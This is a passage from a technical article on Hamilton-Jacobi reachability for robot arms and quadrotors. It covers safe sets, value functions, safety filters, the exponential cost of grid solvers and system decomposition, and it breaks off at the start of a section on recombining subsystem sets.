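# Reachability analysis for robot arms with six-dimensional dynamics, and the learned safe sets used in its place

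## What a safe set is and how Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it

Reachability analysis is a branch of control theory that determines which states a moving system can reach, and which it can avoid, over a period of time. Engineers use it to check the safety of aircraft, cars and robots. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the problem as a game between a controller, which steers the system away from failure, and a disturbance (a gust, friction, an error in the model), which steers it towards failure. Solving a partial differential equation shows which player wins from each state. The method handles nonlinear dynamics, limited actuators and worst-case disturbances together, and it also produces a control law. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the motion. A robot arm with three motor-driven joints has six variables, an angle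 and a velocity for each joint, which is about the most the standard computation can handle. For larger arms, and often for this one too, researchers train neural networks to approximate the result.

A safe set is a set of states from which the robot is supposed to be able to avoid failure. It is smaller than the set of states in which the robot has not yet failed, and the example of a single joint shows why.

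### One joint approaching its limit

Take a joint turning towards its mechanical stop. Its motor can change its velocity by at most a, in radians per second squared. Let v be the velocity and r the angle still left before the stop. The best available action is to brake at full strength. The velocity then reaches zero after v/a seconds, and in that time the joint turns through an angle of v²/(2a). The joint stops in time only if this braking angle fits into the angle that remains, so v²/(2a) ≤ r, or

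v ≤ √(2ar).

With a = 5 rad/s² and 0.4 rad left before the stop, the highest safe velocity is √4 = 2 rad/s, at which a fully braked joint comes to rest just as it touches the stop. A joint at 2.5 rad/s needs 0.625 rad to stop, so even under full braking it hits the stop 0.2 seconds later, still turning at 1.5 rad/s. When braking begins, its angle is within the limit and its velocity may be well within the motor's rating, so a program that checks only the current readings would not detect the problem. An action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

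Real joints do not accelerate exactly as commanded. *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control* (Zanolli and Del Prete, 2023) adds a disturbance of size at most w to the commanded acceleration. In the worst case, the disturbance opposes braking throughout, leaving a deceleration of a − w, and the condition becomes v ≤ √(2(a − w)r). If w is a third of a, the safe speed at 0.4 rad drops from 2 to about 1.63 rad/s, and it falls to zero as w approaches a. A mirrored formula applies to the stop at the other end of the joint's range. The two curves and the velocity limits enclose the joint's whole safe set, so a few inequalities are enough to check whether a state belongs to it.

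An arm is more than a row of such joints. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023), in *VBOC*, write its motion as

M(q)q̈ + q̇ᵀC(q)q̇ + g(q) = u,

where q, q̇ and q̈ are the joint angles, velocities and accelerations, M(q) is the mass matrix, the term with C(q) collects the Coriolis and centrifugal effects, g(q) is the torque that gravity exerts, and u is the torque from the motors. Angles, velocities and torques all have limits. The braking acceleration that a given torque buys at the shoulder therefore depends on how far the elbow is bent and how fast every joint is moving. Obstacles complicate matters further, because they forbid combinations of angles instead of a range for each joint. No square-root formula covers this, and one has to define the safe set in general terms and compute it.

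### Failure sets, invariant sets and tubes

The state x lists the variables that determine the robot's motion, which for an arm are the joint angles and velocities. The dynamics ẋ = f(x, u, d) give the rate of change of the state under a control u and a disturbance d, each from a bounded set. The failure set F contains the states that the robot must never reach, such as those in collision or beyond a joint limit. A function ℓ(x) measures the signed distance to F, positive outside F and zero or negative inside.

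The viability kernel is the largest set of states from which the robot can respect all constraints forever. For the single joint, it is the region that the braking curves enclose. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some admissible control keeps the next state in the set, so the robot can remain there indefinitely. The viability kernel is the largest control-invariant set, but much smaller ones exist. For example, if the motors can hold the arm up against gravity, the set of all collision-free resting positions is control invariant because the arm can stay where it is. This set is easy to find but of limited use. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that a controller whose plans must all end at rest within a short horizon makes the robot move slowly.

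Hamilton-Jacobi reachability comes at the problem from the unsafe side. The backward reachable tube for a horizon of T seconds contains every state from which the worst disturbance can force the robot into F at some moment within those T seconds, whatever the control. At 2.5 rad/s with 0.4 rad to go, the joint is outside the tube for a horizon of 0.1 seconds, because it has not yet reached the stop by then, and inside the tube for 0.2 seconds. So the tube grows with the horizon. For the joint it stops growing once the horizon exceeds the time that the fastest permitted motion needs to come to rest. When the failure set does not change over time, the complement of the tube shrinks towards the viability kernel as the horizon lengthens, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). No control-invariant set outside F extends beyond that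 limit, as *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes, so a controller that uses it gives up no state that it could have kept safe. (With disturbances in the model, both the kernel and invariance have to hold against the worst of them.)

The robot can avoid failure from every state in a subset of the viability kernel, but it may have to leave the subset to do so, because the subset need not be control invariant. Suppose an approximate safe set for the joint allows the full 2 rad/s at 0.4 rad from the stop but, through an error in the cautious direction, only 1 rad/s at 0.3 rad, where the true bound is √3 ≈ 1.73 rad/s. A joint that starts at 0.4 rad and 2 rad/s and brakes as hard as it can still arrives at 0.3 rad with 1.73 rad/s. It can still avoid the stop, but it is now outside the approximate set. A control scheme that requires the joint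 to stay in the set then has no control that meets this requirement. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) start from this difficulty in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*. They assume only a conservative subset of the ideal set, and they stress that it is not control invariant in general.

### The value function and its equation

The formulation in use today comes from *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005). Its running example was two aircraft, which fail if they come within five miles of each other horizontally. The unsafe region around an aircraft then extends many miles ahead of it and hardly at all behind, because aircraft do not fly backwards. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues, explains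 how the method determines whether failure is unavoidable from a given state. Since a yes-or-no answer is awkward to compute with, the method computes how close to failure the system will come if both players do their best, and the sign of the result gives the answer.

That answer is the value function:

V(x, t) = inf over δ, sup over u(·), min over τ from t to T, of ℓ(ξ(τ)).

Here ξ(τ) is the state at time τ on the trajectory that starts from x at time t, and T is the end of the horizon. The minimum over τ is the margin at the trajectory's closest approach to failure. The control signal u(·) maximizes this margin (sup), and the disturbance minimizes it (inf). The disturbance follows a strategy δ, which may react to the control's present value but not to its future values. Mitchell and colleagues gave the disturbance this small advantage so that any resulting error would enlarge the unsafe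 set. The tube is the set where V ≤ 0.

For the single joint, with one stop, no disturbance and a long horizon, V has a closed form. The margin ℓ is the remaining angle r. If the joint is moving towards the stop, its smallest margin under full braking is V = r − v²/(2a). If it is at rest or moving away, the margin is smallest now, so V = r. At 0.4 rad from the stop, V is 0.3 rad for a velocity of 1 rad/s towards it, zero for 2 rad/s and −0.225 rad for 2.5 rad/s, which means the joint would need to travel 0.225 rad past the stop to finish braking.

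For an arm there is no such formula, and V has to come from an equation. The idea behind it is dynamic programming. Over a very short time h, the margin from now on is the smaller of two things: the margin at this instant, ℓ(x), and the best margin obtainable from the state a moment later,

V(x, t) ≈ min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x + h f(x, u, d), t + h) }.

To first order, moving ahead by h changes V by h times (∂V/∂t + ∇V · f). Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides, and dropping the factor h because it does not affect which terms are zero, leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. In the form that Borquez (2026) uses in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, it reads

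min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x),

where

H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state. The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes along each state variable, and its dot product with f is the rate at which the robot's motion changes V. The Hamiltonian H is this second rate when the control is chosen to maximize it and the disturbance to minimize it. The terminal condition is V(x, T) = ℓ(x) because no future remains at the end of the horizon, so V equals the current margin. A solver starts from this condition and works backwards in time. The outer minimum keeps V from exceeding ℓ, and at each state at least one of the two terms must be zero. If the smallest margin occurs now, V = ℓ, and if it occurs later, V stays constant along the trajectory that the optimal control and disturbance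 produce.

The joint's formula passes this test. When the joint moves towards the stop, the gradient of V is −1 with respect to angle and −v/a with respect to velocity, so ∇V · f = −v − (v/a)u, where u is now the acceleration. The maximum of this expression is zero, reached under full braking (u = −a).

Without the term ℓ − V, the equation would determine only whether the robot is in the failure set at the final instant, so a controller that drove into an obstacle and out the other side before then would count as avoiding it. Bansal and colleagues call the set computed this way a backward reachable set, and the version that counts failure at any moment a backward reachable tube. Mitchell and colleagues computed the tube with an augmented game, in which the disturbance may freeze the motion whenever the control tries to bring the trajectory back out of the failure set. They proved that the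 zero level of the solution is then exactly the boundary of the unsafe states. The correction takes one line of code in the GPU solver from Weekly and Bayen's *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026), which keeps the smaller of the old and new values after each backward step.

V generally has kinks, for instance where passing an obstacle on the left and on the right are equally good, and its gradient does not exist there. Mitchell and colleagues therefore use the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that allows kinks and still identifies the correct function. It is continuous over the whole state space. An older approach computed the minimum time to reach the failure set. That function can jump at the boundary of the unsafe region and is constant outside it, so it gives no information about how to act in states that are still safe but close to danger.

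### From the gradient to a safety filter

The maximisation inside the Hamiltonian already contains a control law. The safe control is the u that attains the maximum:

u*(x) = the u that maximises, over the admissible controls, the minimum over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The safest control makes the safety margin grow as fast as possible, or shrink as slowly as possible, under the worst disturbance. For the joint, this is full braking. For an arm, the torques enter the dynamics linearly and each has its own limits, so the safest control always runs every motor at full torque in one direction or the other, which control engineers call bang-bang control.

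To avoid moving this way all the time, an arm usually has a safety filter, a layer between an ordinary controller and the motors. This nominal controller can be anything, including a neural network trained without regard to safety. The simplest filter uses the converged value function V(x), computed over a horizon long enough that the tube has stopped growing. The filter passes the nominal command through while V(x) > 0 and applies u*(x) instead when V(x) reaches zero. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because it intervenes only when the next wrong command could make failure unavoidable.

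Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, point out that u* is often not the only safe control. At the boundary, any control that does not let V fall is safe, and a filter can make the motion smoother by picking the one closest to the nominal command. A safety filter can also act earlier, by requiring that V fall no faster than γV, where γ is a number that the engineer chooses. Take the joint at 0.4 rad and 1.5 rad/s, where V = 0.175. With γ = 20 per second, the requirement excludes no controls. With γ = 5, the joint must brake at about 2.1 rad/s² or more, out of a maximum of 5. Borquez and colleagues prove that some admissible control always meets the requirement, for any γ from zero upwards, provided that V is differentiable. The proof therefore does not cover the kinks in V, where the best direction changes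 abruptly.

### What the exact solution guarantees

The sign of V determines whether a state is safe, and *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives the precise conditions. If V(x, t) > 0, then for every disturbance strategy there is a control that avoids failure over the whole horizon. If V(x, t) < 0, some disturbance strategy causes failure under every control. Neither condition covers states with V = 0, and counting them as unsafe removes only the boundary from the safe set. The robot may still escape failure from a state with negative V by applying u*, since the actual disturbance may be milder than the worst one.

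All of this concerns the model, and it carries over to a physical arm only as far as several assumptions hold.

The dynamics f must be accurate, including what the motors can deliver. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VRA*, show how a plausible braking limit can fail. An electric motor on a fixed supply voltage has less voltage to spare at high speed, so it brakes weakly at first and harder as the joint slows. In their hardware tests, commands that respected the assumed limits but exceeded what the voltage could support led to vibration or task failure near the joint limits. In the running example, a motor that brakes at 4 rad/s² instead of 5 needs 0.5 rad to stop from 2 rad/s. The joint therefore overruns its limit by 0.1 rad from a state that the model put at the edge of safety. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) makes the point more generally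 about sets computed in advance from a model assumed to be perfect, and proposes starting from a conservative set and revising it as the robot learns its own dynamics.

The disturbance must stay within its bound. A generous bound can cover a good deal of model error, but it makes the safe set smaller. It can also be more pessimistic than necessary, because the game lets d jump at any instant. A payload of unknown but constant mass is therefore treated as one whose mass may change abruptly and always for the worse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this pessimism.

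The controller must know the state x accurately, because V(x) is of little use if the robot's estimate of x is wrong. The simulations in Borquez's 2026 paper assume perfect state estimation and an exact model to isolate a different effect. The disturbance bound can sometimes account for sensor noise. For a joint under proportional-derivative control, where the commanded acceleration is a weighted sum of the position and velocity errors, Zanolli and Del Prete show that the bound is the position gain times the largest error in measured position, plus the velocity gain times the largest error in measured velocity. For nonlinear control laws, they can give only conservative estimates.

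Borquez isolates the effect of sampling. The filter's guarantee assumes that it can switch at the instant V reaches zero, but a digital controller holds each command for a fixed interval. If a joint is at 0.4 rad and 1.95 rad/s, V is about +0.02, so the filter lets the nominal controller accelerate at 5 rad/s² for a hundredth of a second. At the next reading V is about −0.02, and the joint is going to overrun its stop. Practitioners usually switch a little early, at some hand-tuned positive value of V. Borquez replaces this value with a second computation. He treats the tube itself as the failure set, finds the states from which worst-case control and disturbance could reach it within one sampling interval, and triggers the filter at the edge of the enlarged set. His proof covers the interval before the switch. After the switch he relies on the continuous-time result, although the controller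 also holds each safe command for a full interval. Zanolli and Del Prete close that gap for a single joint. A joint that comes to rest at its upper stop early in an interval keeps accelerating backwards until the interval ends, and they derive how wide its range must be for this to be safe. Without disturbance, the range must be at least a times the interval squared, or 0.05 rad for a = 5 rad/s² and a tenth of a second, which almost any joint satisfies.

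The theory also requires that the dynamics not change too abruptly with the state, which rules out contact with a perfectly rigid surface. The converged V assumes that the failure set does not move, which is false when a person walks past the arm. Using V requires solving the equation. V has a formula for the single joint, but for coupled joints, the standard solvers compute it at the points of a grid over the whole state space, and each added variable multiplies the number of points.

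## How the cost of a grid grows from two state variables to six

Level-set methods compute V on a grid. They are named for the boundary of the safe set, which is the level set V = 0. The user chooses a range for each state variable and a number of points N along it. With n state variables and the same N for each, the grid has Nⁿ points. Bansal and colleagues advise making the ranges wide enough to enclose the whole reachable tube and note that a finer grid gives a more accurate result.

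### One backward step

The solver first writes the margin ℓ(x) at every grid point, since V equals ℓ at the end of the horizon. It then repeats four operations, each time moving a short interval Δt back from the end:

1. At each point, it estimates the gradient of V by subtracting the values at neighbouring points and dividing by the spacing.
2. It picks the control that maximises ∇V · f and the disturbance that minimises it. Since an arm's safest control always uses full torque, the solver only has to check the sign of one number per motor.
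3. It evaluates the Hamiltonian H with those choices.
4. It replaces V by V + Δt · H, unless the old value was smaller, in which case the old value stays.

In the single-joint example, r is the angle left before the stop, v is the velocity towards it, and the maximum braking rate a is 5 rad/s². At 0.4 rad and 2 rad/s, the stored value V starts at the margin ℓ = r = 0.4. The margin does not depend on velocity, so the gradient is initially 1 along the r axis and 0 along the v axis. H is therefore −2, and a step of 0.01 seconds lowers V to 0.38. V drops by less at lower velocities, so the gradient along the v axis becomes −0.01. The maximisation now selects braking, which raises H to −2 + 5 × 0.01 = −1.95, and the second step lowers V to 0.3605. Each further step accounts for a little more braking. On a fine grid, V settles close to zero after 0.4 seconds' worth of steps, the time the joint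 takes to stop. The exact formula r − v²/(2a) also gives zero. Where the joint is moving away from the stop, H is positive, and the rule in the fourth operation keeps V at ℓ.

More accurate solvers use more neighbouring cells. The GPU solver of Weekly and Bayen estimates each component of the gradient from six cells along the corresponding axis and makes three passes over the grid for every time step. This improves accuracy where V is smooth, but the formula cannot reach its nominal accuracy at kinks. They report that smearing at kinks causes most of the disagreement between their solver and two others.

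### Why a finer grid needs shorter time steps

At a kink, the slope measured towards the left neighbour differs from the slope measured towards the right one, and the solver has to combine the two. The usual recipe, the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, evaluates H at their average and adds a correction proportional to their difference. Let p⁻ and p⁺ be the two slopes along one axis, and let s be the fastest rate at which that variable can change. The update is then

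V_new = V + Δt · [ H(x, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + s (p⁺ − p⁻)/2 ],

with one such correction for each axis. The correction blurs V slightly, and this blurring is what keeps the computation stable.

To see why, suppose that there is one variable, that it changes at a rate f, and that the grid spacing is Δx. Writing out the slopes turns the update into a weighted sum of three old values:

- the point's own value, with weight 1 − sΔt/Δx
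- the right neighbour's value, with weight (s + f)Δt/(2Δx)
- the left neighbour's value, with weight (s − f)Δt/(2Δx)

The weights add up to one. As long as none is negative, the new value is an average of old ones, and an error in the old values cannot grow. The first weight turns negative when Δt exceeds Δx/s. Errors can then grow from step to step until they swamp the solution. In physical terms, the state must not be able to travel further than the neighbouring grid point within one time step. With n variables the condition becomes

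Δt ≤ 1 / (s₁/Δx₁ + … + sₙ/Δxₙ),

and the right-hand side is the step that Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, use in their solver library.

Halving the grid spacing halves the permitted time step. A grid with N points along each of n axes has Nⁿ points, and the number of time steps grows in proportion to N, so the work grows roughly as Nⁿ⁺¹. Doubling the resolution takes 8 times as much work with two variables, 32 times with four and 128 times with six. Timings from Weekly and Bayen are close to this rule. Their solver takes 16.4 milliseconds for a four-dimensional problem with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. That is 13.5 times as long, compared with about 12 times under the rule.

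### The arithmetic for a three-joint arm

Suppose each joint of an arm has an angular range of 2π and velocities between −10 and +10 rad/s, and each stored value takes 4 bytes. The table gives the size of the grid for several values of N. Its third column gives the highest velocity that the first-order scheme above, once converged, classifies as safe for the single joint at 0.4 rad from the stop. The exact value is 2 rad/s.

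| Points per axis | Velocity spacing (rad/s) | Computed safe speed (rad/s) | Points, three joints | Memory, three joints | Points, six joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.82 | 1.04 | 3.0 million | 12 MB | 8.9 trillion |
| 31 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.89 billion | 3.55 GB | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 51 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 17.6 billion | 70.4 GB | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 101 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 1.06 trillion | 4.25 TB | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

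Even the finest of these grids has only 10,201 points for one joint, which has two state variables. For two joints, it has 104 million points, which take up about 0.4 GB. A third joint multiplies both figures by another 10,201.

The memory column gives the size of one copy of V. A solver usually needs at least two copies, for the old and new values, and a careless design needs many more. Bui and colleagues point out that the older MATLAB program, ToolboxLS, stores each intermediate quantity, such as the slope along each axis, in a separate array as large as the grid. Their library computes each new value in one go and discards the intermediate results. Using the finished table also takes more reads as the number of dimensions grows. A controller that interpolates between the corners of a grid cell reads 4 values for one joint, 64 for three joints and 4,096 for six.

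Computing time grows faster than memory because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. If every joint can accelerate at 5 rad/s², the stability condition allows steps of about 16 milliseconds on the 12-point grid and 1.8 milliseconds on the 101-point grid. A one-second horizon then takes 61 steps on the coarse grid, or about 180 million point updates. On the fine grid it takes 553 steps and about 590 trillion updates, roughly three million times as many.

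The 12-point grid would run on any laptop, but it is too coarse to be accurate near a joint limit. Its velocity points closest to zero are −0.91 and +0.91 rad/s, and the next one up is 2.73. At 0.4 rad from the stop, all the speeds whose safety is in doubt fall between two of these points, and the scheme puts the highest safe speed at 1.04 rad/s, about half the true value. Interpolation between −0.91 and +0.91 also makes a joint at rest appear to be moving, so the grid classifies a resting joint as unsafe anywhere within about 0.17 rad of its stop. Neighbouring grid angles are 0.57 rad apart, so the tip of an outstretched one-metre arm moves more than half a metre between them, which leaves room for a post or a person's arm. The tip still moves 13 centimetres with 51 points and 6 centimetres with 101.

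Grid spacing is only a rough guide to error, however. In the joint example, the coarse angle axis adds no error, because V changes linearly with r and a straight line through two points reproduces it exactly. All the error comes from the velocity axis, where V is curved. A second-order formula, which fits a parabola through three points, would remove most of this error at the same spacing. An engineer can also put more points on the axes that need them, or narrow the velocity range.

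For the joint, the error is on the cautious side, because V curves downwards and both the blurring and the interpolation lower it. Where two ways round an obstacle are equally good, V is the larger of two margins and has a kink that points downwards, so the blurring raises V and some unsafe states can be classified as safe.

Solver settings can matter as much as grid spacing. In Weekly and Bayen's four-dimensional tests, their solver and a widely used reference library produced unsafe sets that differed in size by more than 7 per cent on identical grids. Their solver's set was smaller, so it classified more states as safe. They traced the gap to the strength of the blurring correction and to how each program extrapolates V beyond the edge of the grid, which the unsafe set touched in this problem. With both settings aligned, the difference fell to 0.6 per cent or less. When grid solutions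 are called exact, it therefore means that they converge to the right answer as the grid becomes finer. At the resolutions that are practical in four dimensions, a few per cent of the unsafe set can depend on numerical settings.

For an arm with six joints, and so twelve state variables, refining the grid is not an option. A grid with 12 points per axis has 8.9 trillion points and takes up 36 TB. A grid of 244 million points, which takes up about 1 GB, has 25 points per axis for three joints but only 5 for six. The only velocities on the six-joint grid would be −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 rad/s.

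### How far researchers have pushed grids

In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) put the practical limit of level-set methods at five dimensions. They mention attempts to reach seven with a very coarse grid, but say the computed value function quickly accumulated numerical errors.

In the same year, Li (2020), in *Enabling Safe and Robust Control of Robots via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, analysed a six-variable model of a car, known as the bicycle model, which he described as previously intractable. He split the model into overlapping parts with at most three variables each and accepted a larger unsafe set in return. The computation took 17 minutes on a 12-core processor, but because it did not use a six-dimensional grid, it is little evidence of what a full grid can do.

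Bui and colleagues used a full six-dimensional grid to compute how far an underwater vehicle can stray from its planned path. With 25 points per axis, the run took 24 hours on a 16-thread desktop processor. They list the same problem as impossible for the MATLAB toolbox. In their experience, six dimensions is the limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory.

The other timings in the paper do not rise consistently with grid size. A five-dimensional grid of 102 million points took 7 seconds according to one table and 0.72 according to another, while a four-dimensional grid with an eighth as many points took 19 seconds. The time evidently depends on the system and the settings as well as the number of points.

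Extrapolating from that one six-dimensional run to finer grids is fairer, because the system stays the same. If each update took the same time, a grid with 51 points per axis would take about 150 days on the same processor, and one with 101 points about 50 years. An arm might well take longer, since its accelerations have to be computed from the torques using the mass matrix. An attempt to run a grid solver on a three-joint arm failed, as the section on that arm describes.

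Faster hardware increases a grid's resolution by much less than it increases speed. Bui (2021), in *Hardware and Software Acceleration for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, designed a circuit for a programmable chip that solves four-dimensional problems up to 14 times faster than OptimizedDP. He used it to recompute the safe set of a small robot car while a person moved an obstacle around the room. Work grows as Nⁿ⁺¹, where N is the number of points per axis and n is the number of dimensions, so a fourteenfold speed-up allows 1.7 times as many points per axis in four dimensions and less than 1.5 times as many in six. A thousandfold speed-up would allow 2.7 times as many in six dimensions.

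The GPU solver of Weekly and Bayen shows how much such gains are worth at low dimension. On one workstation graphics card it recomputes the safe set

- 74 to 147 times a second for a two-dimensional vehicle drifting in wind, with 200 points per axis
- 112 times a second for a three-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per axis, or about 10 times a second with 101
- 61 times a second for a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per axis, or 4.5 times a second with 51

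At such speeds, a robot can use a safe set that reflects the current wind or friction instead of one computed before the mission. Weekly and Bayen do not claim to have changed the scaling, and write that "we only move the constants". They call 31 points per axis coarse and speak of a "4D ceiling". For systems with more than four dimensions, they recommend splitting the system or learning the value function.

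That ceiling applies to computation inside the control loop, and an offline computation can take much longer. Scaling up the time for a four-dimensional grid with 31 points per axis, to account for the extra points and axes, gives about 24 seconds for a six-dimensional grid at the same resolution. The real figure would be higher, because the array would no longer fit in the card's fast cache, which the solver relies on for speed, and an arm's dynamics take longer to evaluate. But even a run a hundred times longer would finish within an hour, so computing time alone probably does not rule out a coarse six-dimensional grid on current hardware.

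Whether computing the value function V of a three-joint arm is intractable thus depends on the grid's resolution. It is feasible with 12 or 25 points per axis, and probably with 31 on a good GPU. These grids are too coarse to show where the boundary of the safe set runs near joint limits and small obstacles, and a safety filter needs V to be accurate at that boundary. At 51 points, two copies of V take 141 GB, which a large server can hold but a robot's onboard computer generally cannot. At 101 points, they take 8.5 TB. Each new payload or obstacle arrangement then requires another run. For a six-joint arm, none of this hardware could handle a grid of useful resolution.

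### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the growth

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) proved in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* that, for a related class of problems, no method can avoid this exponential growth, even one that doesn't use a grid. In their setting, at each discrete time step a controller in state x applies a control u and incurs a cost g(x, u). The next state y is then drawn at random with probability density P(y | x, u). Each step into the future multiplies the weight of a cost by a discount factor α below one. The value function J* gives the lowest expected total discounted cost from each state.

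The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The states fill a cube with n dimensions and the controls a cube with m dimensions.
- The cost is bounded.
- Both g and P are Lipschitz continuous, which means that they change by at most a constant K times the change in their arguments.
- The algorithm learns about the problem only by asking for the values of g and P at points of its choice. It may choose each point in the light of earlier answers, and its arithmetic is perfectly precise.
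- It must find J* to within an error ε at every state, for every problem in the class.

Under these conditions the number of questions that any algorithm must ask in the worst case is at least a constant times

(1 / ((1 − α)² ε))²ⁿ⁺ᵐ,

provided that K is large enough. If the process also forgets its starting state quickly, (1 − α)² becomes 1 − α. Known discretisation methods need no more questions than this, up to a constant factor, so the exponent is the right one for this class.

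Each query in the proof concerns a triple (y, x, u), which has 2n + m coordinates. The proof divides the space of triples into small cells with sides of length δ. An algorithm that makes far fewer queries than there are cells leaves most of them unexamined. An adversary can then make low-value next states slightly more likely in some of the unexamined cells, and high-value ones less likely by the same amount in others. Because P may change only gradually, the alteration within a cell can be no larger than about δ. The algorithm's queries still return the same answers, so its result is the same for the original problem and the altered one. But the true value function has dropped, by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α) in the version with quick forgetting. If the drop exceeds 2ε, the result is wrong for at least one of the two problems. The cells therefore have to be small, and the algorithm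 has to query a fixed fraction of them.

With the dimensions of a three-joint arm, n = 6 and m = 3, the exponent is 15, and halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 32,768. This number should not be applied to an actual arm, because the exponent is so large due to the algorithm having to learn an unknown random law connecting every pair of states, whereas an engineer knows the arm's equations of motion. The theorem also does not cover Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It assumes that the next state has a Lipschitz probability density, but without random noise an arm's next state is a single point. Reachability also runs in continuous time against an opponent, and its value is the smallest margin along a trajectory instead of a discounted sum.

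Similar reasoning gives a weaker bound for reachability. At the end of the horizon, V equals ℓ. An algorithm that can evaluate ℓ only at sample points needs on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ samples to avoid missing a failure region of radius ε. The number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with n for any method that handles arbitrary failure sets using only point samples. The failure set of a real arm is far from arbitrary because it is determined by joint limits and the shapes of a few bodies.

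Chow and Tsitsiklis note that their 1989 bounds still hold if the algorithm only has to keep the average error small, so an approximate method gains nothing in the worst case by giving up accuracy at a few states. They also argued that finding a nearly optimal control law must be as hard as finding the value function. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, withdrew that argument as insufficient, although they still thought the claim most likely true. Their theorems therefore leave open whether a good controller is easier to find than an accurate value function.

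These worst-case bounds apply to a broad class of problems and weaken as the class narrows. Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a lower exponent if g and P have bounded higher derivatives. The single joint is an extreme case, where one square root replaces the whole grid. A method that handles more than six variables has to use something specific about the robot. The most direct possibility is that some of its state variables hardly affect the others.

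## Why a ten-dimensional quadrotor can be split up and an arm cannot

A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, computed reachable sets for a quadrotor model with ten state variables, four more than a three-joint arm has. A full grid with 51 points per axis would have 1.2 × 10¹⁷ points and take up 476 petabytes. They could avoid it because the ten variables form three groups that do not influence one another.

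### Ten variables in three pieces

The model describes flight near hover. Its equations for one horizontal direction are

ṗx = vx + dx
v̇x = g tan θx
θ̇x = −8θx + ωx
ω̇x = −10θx + 10Sx

where px is the position, vx the velocity, θx the tilt and ωx the tilt rate. The controller chooses Sx, the tilt it asks for, up to 10 degrees. The disturbance dx is wind of up to 0.5 m/s. Four equations of the same form govern the other horizontal direction, y. The vertical motion has two equations, ṗz = vz + dz and v̇z = 0.91Tz − g, with a thrust command Tz between 0 and 2g and wind of up to 1 m/s.

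Chen and colleagues call a group of variables a self-contained subsystem if their rates of change depend only on the variables in the group and on the inputs. The near-hover model has three such subsystems, with four, four and two variables, and they share no controls or disturbances. Chen and Tomlin had already shown in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) that the low-dimensional solutions for fully separate subsystems determine the full solution exactly.

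The separation is partly a modelling choice. Tilting a real quadrotor multiplies its vertical lift by the cosine of the tilt angle. The near-hover model ignores the resulting loss, which is 1.5 per cent at 10 degrees. In the thirteen-variable model for large tilts, covered in a later section, each position coordinate would need a subsystem of nine variables.

As a test, Chen and colleagues computed the states from which the quadrotor can reach a box 2 metres wide, 2 metres deep and 5 metres high within one second. They solved each of the three subsystems on its own grid, with an interval of positions as its target. The quadrotor can be in the box at a given moment exactly when each subsystem can be in its interval at that moment, so a state belongs to the full set if it belongs to all three subsystem sets.

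They also analysed a six-variable quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and can do backflips. Its two rotors produce thrusts T₁ and T₂. Apart from drag, the horizontal acceleration is −(T₁ + T₂) sin φ / m and the vertical acceleration is (T₁ + T₂) cos φ / m − g, where φ is the tilt and m the mass. The difference between the thrusts turns the vehicle. Horizontal and vertical motion both depend on the tilt and its rate ω, so the two subsystems share these two variables. They are (px, vx, φ, ω) and (py, vy, φ, ω), where y is now the height.

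The table compares the number of grid points at 51 points per axis.

| System | State variables | Subsystems | Points, split | Points, full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 2 + 2 | 5,202 | 132,651 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 4 + 4 | 13.5 million | 17.6 billion |
| Near-hover quadrotor | 10 | 4 + 4 + 2 | 13.5 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Three-joint arm | 6 | none | – | 17.6 billion |

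Chen and colleagues give computing times only for the car, whose two subsystems share its heading. With 251 points per axis, the direct computation took about 80 minutes and the split one took about 30 seconds. The resulting sets were indistinguishable. For the quadrotors, Weekly and Bayen's GPU timings suggest that two four-variable subsystems with 51 points per axis would take about half a second.

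Bansal and colleagues also describe a practical use of the ten-variable model in FaSTrack, a method that lets a robot plan quickly with a simple model and uses reachability to bound how far the real vehicle can stray from the plan. They show the quadrotor following a path through obstacles that it discovers in flight.

### When the pieces recombine correctly

Whether the recombined set is right depends on the shape of the failure set and on which inputs the subsystems share.

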